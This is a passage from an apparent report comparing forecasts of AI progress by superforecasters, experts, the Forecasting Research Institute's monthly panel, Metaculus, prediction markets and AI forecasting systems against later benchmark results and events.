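technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, separate several claims that people often run together: that top forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models and that they beat experts. In this tournament only the first held up. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Superforecasters did not beat the experts. And individuals from either group failed to beat two rules that need no judgment at all, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend.

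Tetlock's political experts had lost to similar rules decades earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the rules' success to the choice of questions, since many were about improbable events or quantities that change slowly. People who consider each such question afresh will sometimes predict a change that doesn't happen. But predicting "no change" would have been wrong for all four AI benchmark results in the table. Extrapolating trends had a better chance of working. Grace and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that AI performance in several areas had improved at a regular rate, and suggested that experts could use this in their predictions.

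Combining the forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. On a bell curve, that improvement would lift a middling forecaster to about the 84th percentile. The institute found weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of "no change", and none that they beat trend extrapolation. A median works because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but it cannot correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as the participants did on AI.

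### Why the best forecasters did worst on AI

Superforecasters had earned their title on questions that resolved within about two years, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. On such questions, forecasters usually do better if they start from how often something has happened before and are slow to expect a break with the past. McCluskey found that many of his fellow superforecasters treated AI this way. They suspected that its recent progress was the same kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments, and they remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than enthusiasts predicted. He thought their conclusion was understandable for anyone who followed AI through the headlines, where human-level machines had seemed about 30 years away for most of 75 years.

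The forecasts of spending support his account. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already cost $63 million, according to a leak reported by Astral Codex Ten. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the figures that Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, used in its own model. Epoch put annual spending growth at 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters put it at 6% to 11%, which would be fast for an ordinary industry. Over six years, $35 million grows to $65 million at 11% a year, while $60 million grows to nearly $350 million at 34%, the slowest of Epoch's rates.

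Experts estimated current spending more accurately than they forecast its growth. Their figure of $60 million matched Epoch's, but they expected spending to grow by only 6% to 20% a year. (These answers come from all the experts, not only those in AI.) Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he expected both groups' spending forecasts to prove too low, and the superforecasters' more so. He also guessed that experts might be more accurate on AI in particular, because it was changing so quickly.

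The debates were supposed to pass on what the experts knew, but the experts may have had little to pass on. McCluskey noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. The AI experts he met seemed to have qualified by publishing on catastrophic risks, which is a different skill from building models. A participant who disagreed with him about the danger commented on Astral Codex Ten that most of those who were worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. The tournament needed many more exchanges like the one in which McCluskey got a superforecaster to reconsider his doubt that an AI could ever understand cause and effect, by pointing him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

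The tournament was also badly timed for forecasters who relied on past trends, because it closed at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The superforecasters did expect progress, and their 2030 forecasts on the same three benchmarks hardly differed from the experts', so their mistake was mainly about speed. They expected AI to write three New York Times bestsellers by 2050, while the experts said 2038, and they expected a broadly capable "advanced AI" in 2060, while the experts said 2046. The two groups disagreed much more about AI's economic effects. AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters saw a 2% to 3% chance.

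### Whether four questions are enough

A defender of the superforecasters can reply that the case against them rests on very little evidence. Three of the four results are language models' test scores, and the fourth came from the same wave of progress, so anyone who underestimated that progress in 2022 was bound to miss all four.

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' published probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The evidence would then favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If the results were instead as strongly correlated as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The evidence would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is between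 these two, probably much nearer the second.

Other evidence adds less than it seems to. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters also underestimated AI the most in a separate set of benchmark forecasts, and that this continued in the second year. But the second-year comparison drew partly on forecasts from this tournament, so it counts some of the same errors twice.

The reply rebuts the claim that superforecasters are poor judges of AI in general. It is a much weaker defense of their forecasts of how fast AI would improve, because they were wrong in the same direction about training costs, and their reasons for doubt were mistaken. The tournament gives a modest reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress but none on catastrophe, since accuracy on the resolved questions had no consistent relation to how likely participants thought extinction was.

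### What resolves in 2030

Many more questions can be scored in 2030, when the institute will also pay the second set of bonuses. Some concern the spread and effects of AI, on which almost no questions have been resolved so far: American spending on computer research, the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. Others repeat the climate questions, including the price of hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air. Both groups also expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then. Researchers will be able to check whether the people who were accurate over two or three years are still accurate over eight.

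One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question is easy to resolve, but the answer depends on Bostrom's opinion as well as the state of AI. If he hasn't affirmed it by then, the experts' penalty will be larger by only 0.008. If he has, the superforecasters' penalty will be larger by 0.15, and both groups will again have been badly wrong.

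## The monthly expert panel that began in 2025

The forecasts from the 2022 tournament and from AI Impacts' occasional surveys soon went out of date. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asks the same group of people new questions about AI roughly every month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Several of the panel's forecasts can already be checked against events, and most of those about AI's abilities were too low.

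### Members and methods

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The institute looked for people a government would be likely to consult, whereas earlier surveys had mostly gone to authors at machine-learning conferences. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part.

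Each monthly survey, or wave, has five or six questions. In the first three waves, the typical expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the typical superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters earn $1,000. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. Participants wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves, including more than 600,000 from experts and superforecasters.

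Most questions come with background figures and a written rule for settling the answer. Deadlines range from a few months to decades, so researchers will be able to see whether the members who were right about next year hold unusual views about 2040. They can also compare each member's answers over time. When AI Impacts' forecast for human-level machines moved 13 years closer, part of the change could have come from different people replying. Sarma and colleagues think that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

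The panel still depends on who agrees to join. The institute's lists held about 4,000 experts, of whom 280 (7%) completed a survey, a smaller share than replied to AI Impacts. The other members joined by other routes, such as a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances and found that their main results hardly changed, though reweighting can only correct for recorded traits.

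### Forecasts of what AI can do

The institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet. The fullest check so far is by Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares several of the panel's forecasts, and his own, with what happened. Todd chose the questions and had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so his list is not a neutral sample. The table gives the median expert's forecast on three measures of AI ability.

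| Measure | When experts answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November to December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. The best model had solved 19% of them when the institute wrote its question, and only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. AI passed 90% more than four years before that date.

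LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the experts' forecast for 2030 shortly after they made it. The benchmark's problems change over time, and this score was for the set from the third quarter of 2025. Later models could score lower if a new set is harder, but the institute says the final answer to its forecasting question will be at least 33%.

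A reader's comment on the institute's report makes this miss look less dramatic. The hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. When the experts answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. That gap of three problems could be partly due to luck. Todd, however, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

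An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluator METR measures it, mainly on software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 1.5 hours as the record at 80% success when Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Three days before the survey closed, METR published its result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had already passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts'.

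Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The 27-hour figure is for 50% success, so it does not settle the panel's question. Todd had forecast an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought this was on track.

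One apparent underestimate was partly the institute's fault. According to Todd, most forecasters expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. But the institute had told them that the 2024 figure was 2%, based on an early version of a study whose later version implies about 4.1%. The forecasters therefore predicted that use would double, when it actually grew by about 40%, but their forecast was still too low because the 2024 figure they started from was too low.

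Todd gives two reasons for his errors in forecasting AI's abilities. Progress sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. On a benchmark where scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he treated it as a small step. Most forecasters did better on the economy. They expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and none has appeared.

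### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025, when LEAP asked its experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them giving 30% or less and another quarter giving 81% or more.

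In their written explanations, those who gave high probabilities pointed out that mathematical proofs can be checked, which suits AI, and cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low probabilities said that the problems needed new concepts, which current AI could not produce. They also noted that people had solved only one problem in 25 years and that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

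AI met the description within about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day. Alpöge guided the search, and *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's contribution should count even on a strict reading of "substantially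 help".

If the institute accepts these proofs without waiting for the prize, all three forecasts resolve as yes, with Brier penalties of 0.81 for the 10% forecast, 0.64 for the 20% and 0.16 for the 60%. This miss alone would prove little, but it is in the same direction as the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. People who relied on the base rate made the larger mistake, because 25 years of human attempts were little evidence of what a new method could do.

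Todd himself had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. The panel's answers imply a 50% chance by the late 2030s. The panel was closer than the survey by well over a decade, although its question was easier because it also counted AI helping to solve the problem.

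### How members changed their minds

In Wave 8 the institute repeated a question it had asked about nine months earlier, in Wave 1. Participants rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity an 8 ("century"), agriculture a 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans a 10. The table shows the average rating among people who answered both times.

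| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts and closed about half of the gap between the groups. Much of the individual movement cancelled out, since 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a full point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. News from those nine months seems unlikely to have made so many people expect much less of AI. Some of them probably read a vague scale differently the second time.

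On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for AI reaching an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success is 2028, against 2030 for the experts. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected "advanced AI" 14 years later than experts did. The superforecasters' scepticism about the speed of AI progress has largely gone, although the definitions and participants differ between the two surveys.

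The experts corrected themselves less than their higher ratings suggest. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but eight hours only by 2030. Progress would have to slow sharply for both forecasts to come true, because they allow more than three years for little more than one doubling.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

In Wave 1 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. Readers soon noticed that the institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match.

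A member's forecast of the panel's vote share is different from the probability that member gives the outcome. Suppose a member sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it does not. Under the squared-error scoring that the institute uses, the member's best answer is the expected share, 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%. If the institute scored the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer would be 10%, the share in the likelier case. Nobody can recover the member's 30% from either answer without knowing how the member expects the other panelists to vote.

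By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper's wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The team defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, while a vote gives a definite result to score. It added that the paper's main findings did not depend on this question. But the correction could not repair the data, because at least one superforecaster said he had misread the question and others probably did too, so the 23% mixes answers to different questions.

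The scenarios also caused confusion. Even in the slow-progress scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could unload a dishwasher in some homes. One critic thought AI was very unlikely to achieve all this by 2030 but had no lower option to choose. Some people told the institute that AI had already achieved it.

Good Judgment, which supplies LEAP's superforecasters, later objected to the reporting of Wave 5, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's blog post left out the nuance in its full report. The company has a commercial interest in the Wave 5 question, but in both disputes the problem was in a short summary that people were likely to quote.

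### Forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute used its slow and rapid scenarios again in Wave 9, which covered risk and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' median probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Researchers can score each forecast only if its scenario occurs. Somebody will have to decide which one did, and the earlier dispute showed how differently people read the scenarios.

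Other Wave 9 forecasts are easier to check. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute ruled that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

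Experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026 they expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Readers will be able to check those forecasts against the FBI's total, but the total will not show how much of the loss AI caused.

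## Metaculus and the prediction markets

Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, forecasting platforms and prediction markets are open to almost anyone, and people can change their forecasts the day news breaks. This let the crowd correct its forecasts of when general AI will arrive sooner than the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed did. But the forecasts depend heavily on the exact terms of each question, and markets work worst on distant events and disasters, which matter most for AI risk.

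### A crowd and a price

On Metaculus, people enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a spread of likely values for a numeric one. The site combines the entries into a single forecast, usually a median that gives recent entries more weight. Forecasters don't bet money, but accurate ones earn points and a public reputation, and sometimes a prize.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 45 cents is treated as a probability of 45%. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 15 cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up. Unlike a median of forecasts, which counts a casual guess as much as a careful one, a market gives more weight to people who stake more.

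Manifold uses play money, Polymarket uses cryptocurrency, and Kalshi is an American exchange that trades in dollars. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) puts June's trading at about $9.4 billion on Kalshi and $4.3 billion on Polymarket, much of it driven by the football World Cup. *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that both platforms had a strong reputation for predicting elections until they misread Wisconsin's Democratic primary in August. One upset is weak evidence that their odds are unreliable, because a candidate correctly given a 90% chance of winning still loses one time in ten.

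### The questions Open Philanthropy commissioned

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run 111 questions about AI progress, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away and prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the aggregate forecast as it stood when each question closed.

Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, as both groups in the 2022 tournament did, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. Prieto doubts that some of these measures track AI at all. For instance, the list of the world's 500 fastest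 supercomputers consists mostly of machines that run scientific simulations.

Metaculus's AI forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Prieto used a logarithmic score that gives zero to a forecast treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site, and about 30% scored below zero. When forecasters overestimated a value, they often did so by a wide margin. The true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. With good calibration, it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Neither a nearer deadline nor more forecasters improved the score.

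Forecasts were better on a smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020. Some of Metaculus's best forecasters and a number of AI safety specialists answered them, averaging 1.77 on the 11 numeric questions that had resolved. The questions were different, so the specialists may not be the reason for the improvement. Prieto also cites Metaculus's own analysis of 152 resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 numeric. On both types, the forecasts clearly beat chance but scored below the site's average, so Metaculus's record on AI up to 2023 was weaker than its reputation suggests.

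### The moving date of general AI

Journalists and policy writers often quote two other Metaculus forecasts. One comes from Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the other from a question with a stricter definition of general AI. The table shows how the median dates moved. The figures for 2020, spring 2022 and spring 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki.

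| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |

Most of the change came during 2022, before ChatGPT and about a year ahead of the 13-year shift in AI Impacts' surveys.

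It may also have overreacted. According to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median forecast for weakly general AI was at one point 18 October 2025, and the question was still open after that date. Between spring 2023 and October 2025, the median moved 21 months later, even though AI was repeatedly passing benchmarks earlier than forecast.

The resolution criteria explain much of this. A single system has to pass a Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. It also has to match a good student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. It must work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and explore all 24 rooms of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge.

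*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions, because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the system fail. But the Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, in a format without judges. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous". The SAT condition is hard to check, because AI companies rarely publish their training data and outsiders can't count the exams in it. An AI could prove famous theorems and still not settle the question, because nobody had organised the tests.

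The harder question requires a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. The forecast date therefore depends on robotics as well as reasoning. It is not a forecast of "AGI" in the economic sense, though some people quote it as one.

The forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. In October 2025, Metaculus users expected superintelligence 32.8 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, October 2027, gives mid-2030, three years before the median date for general AI. Medians from separate questions needn't add up exactly, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for general AI. Still, forecasts that put superintelligence before general AI suggest that many people were using their own definitions of these terms instead of the written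 criteria.

### One Olympiad, several answers

In February 2022 two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out the terms. A reader then opened a Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In its early days, one trader's bets alone moved the price from 58% to 40%.

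The price later climbed, and at one point in 2025 it was 82%. Traders who still had doubts pointed out that Google DeepMind's system could not do combinatorics, and that in 2024 it had needed days for problems that contestants get four and a half hours to solve (the argument is still on Manifold). By 12 July 2025, during the contest, the price had fallen to 45%. Later that month Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

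For an event that happened, a 45% forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.30, slightly worse than a 50% forecast. The 82% price would have scored 0.03. Both are far better than the 2.3% and 8.6% that superforecasters and experts had given in 2022, but the traders had almost three more years of news. The 45% forecast may even have been reasonable. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If the paper had included one more hard problem, the medal would have been silver.

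Other markets on the same contest came out differently. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved as No on 29 July because the winning models were experimental and the public could not use them. Polymarket's version would pay out if either of two named prize organisations showed that an AI had won its challenge. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records 929 traders, $1 million in volume and late trades that priced Yes at a tenth of a cent. That price would be badly wrong as an estimate of the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard, because the experimental models did reach it.

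### Where markets fail on AI risk

The accuracy of a market price depends on how much effort traders put into correcting it, and they have little to gain from doing so on AI questions. CryptoNexa counted more than $5.4 billion in trading on the winner of the World Cup across Kalshi and Polymarket, over 5,000 times the volume of Polymarket's Olympiad question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of Metaculus's harder question, had 23 traders and closes in 2100.

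Long deadlines make this worse, because they lock up money. Suppose traders can bet on whether something impossible will happen within five years, and a Yes share costs 10 cents. Buying No for 90 cents earns 10 cents over five years, or 2.1% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, even a trader who is certain of the answer won't buy No, unless the platform pays interest on stakes. So a price of 10 cents may reflect a real danger or none.

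Traders also bet on how a question's wording will be interpreted, as the Olympiad markets show. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power. It would pay if he were "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and the column's example of an unclear case is half an hour in a stuck lift. AI risk questions are full of similarly ambiguous phrases, and somebody must decide what it means for an AI to "cause" an attack or to "escape" its developers' control.

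Staff at an AI company may know a model's test results weeks before anyone else, and their bets would make the price more accurate. But outsiders who fear trading against them may stay away, leaving the market even thinner. Insiders could also cause the event they bet on, for instance by moving a release forward by a day. Outside AI, a Stanford study that CryptoNexa reports on blamed the design of Polymarket's bitcoin contracts for manipulation of how they settled.

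A prediction market cannot measure the probability of human extinction. A Yes contract pays out only when nobody is left to collect, so it is worthless even to a buyer who is sure of being right, and its price will stay near zero whatever traders believe. Two people can still bet on extinction if the one who expects it is paid first, while he can still spend the money. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. In effect, Yudkowsky has taken out a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

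### What interest rates might reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied the same idea to whole economies in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. If they expect to die soon, they also have less reason to save. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, and the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, should rise. A standard formula in economics puts it roughly like this:

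real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × growth in consumption

Here θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, θ at 1, no risk of extinction and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. The rate would be 21% if everyone were sure that AI would raise growth to 20%. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far below that, and the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

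The bond-market argument avoids several weaknesses of prediction markets. Bond markets are enormous, no committee has to interpret a question, and people who fear extinction can benefit by borrowing and spending before it comes. If investors were ignoring an obvious danger, others could make money by trading against them.

In practice that would be hard. A trader who bet on rising rates could be right about AI and still lose for ten years, and clients seldom wait that long. Rates also respond to ageing populations, government borrowing and central banks, so nobody can directly isolate the effect of AI. Expectations about AI could even push rates down, because workers who expect machines to take their jobs have a reason to save more. The formula uses average growth, which is a poor guide to those workers' own prospects. Investors may also be wrong. They have no better record on AI than anyone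 else in this report, and the argument shows at most what they believe.

Interest rates are also a poor measure of small risks. Suppose lenders see a 50% chance that within 30 years they will be dead or so rich that repayment hardly matters. They will want twice as much back, which takes only an extra 2.3% a year. A 10% chance adds about 0.35 percentage points. A 5% chance of extinction spread over 75 years, close to the median AI researcher's estimate, adds less than 0.1 points, far too little to detect among the other influences on rates. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors do not confidently expect upheaval soon, but not that the risk of catastrophe is small.

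### AI forecasters

Since 2024 AI systems have entered the same forecasting contests as people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests them on questions about future events. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a computer generates the rest from data such as share prices. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which depend less on looking up data.

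"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

The result still came sooner than most people on the institute's own panel had expected. Early in 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert said 2030, according to Good Judgment. Metaculus reports that a straight line through the benchmark's results up to October 2025 had pointed to November 2026. AI has reached parity but has not yet beaten the benchmark, so the comparison isn't final, but the straight-line projection looks closer than the panel's median forecasts.

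Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters had last taken part in July 2024, when they mostly worked alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. The institute compares their old scores with AI scores on new questions by adjusting for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this method grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also pointed to earlier results in which the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A system that copies the market will be about as accurate as the market without adding any information. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here too, but its objection to the old baseline is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

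Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, in which ten of its professional forecasters and many AI systems answer the same new questions each season. The professionals' forecasts are hidden from the AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the ten best AI systems against the professionals' team. A negative score means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | AI team's score |
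|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals have won every season, but their last two leads could easily be due to chance. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, and by summer only four did. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, adds that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone. He works with a company that builds such systems, though a year earlier he had doubted that they could compete.

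These contests mostly concern elections, prices and company news over a few months. When forecasting AI itself, AI forecasters have made the same mistake as humans. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that as late as summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. He also reports that about a year ago AI systems did much worse on conditional forecasts, which governments need to predict what a new rule would change.

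Part of the reason may be that Metaculus, in its standard prompt, advises its own AI forecasters to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", on the grounds that the world usually changes slowly. The superforecasters of 2022 reasoned the same way about AI.

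## One-year forecasts and trend lines

Forecasters who gave extra weight to the status quo have often underestimated AI, so people who expect rapid change might do better. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025. The readers estimated how well AI would score on five benchmarks, how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models, how much money AI companies would make, and how many Americans would call technology the country's biggest problem. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

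### The 2025 survey

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were self-selected and already followed the subject. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, while the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had put it in 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

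Besides FrontierMath, the survey used four benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems. A model scores 0 if it does no better than the code it starts with, and 1 if it matches a strong human solution. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in real Python software, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld covers simple tasks on a desktop computer.

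| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
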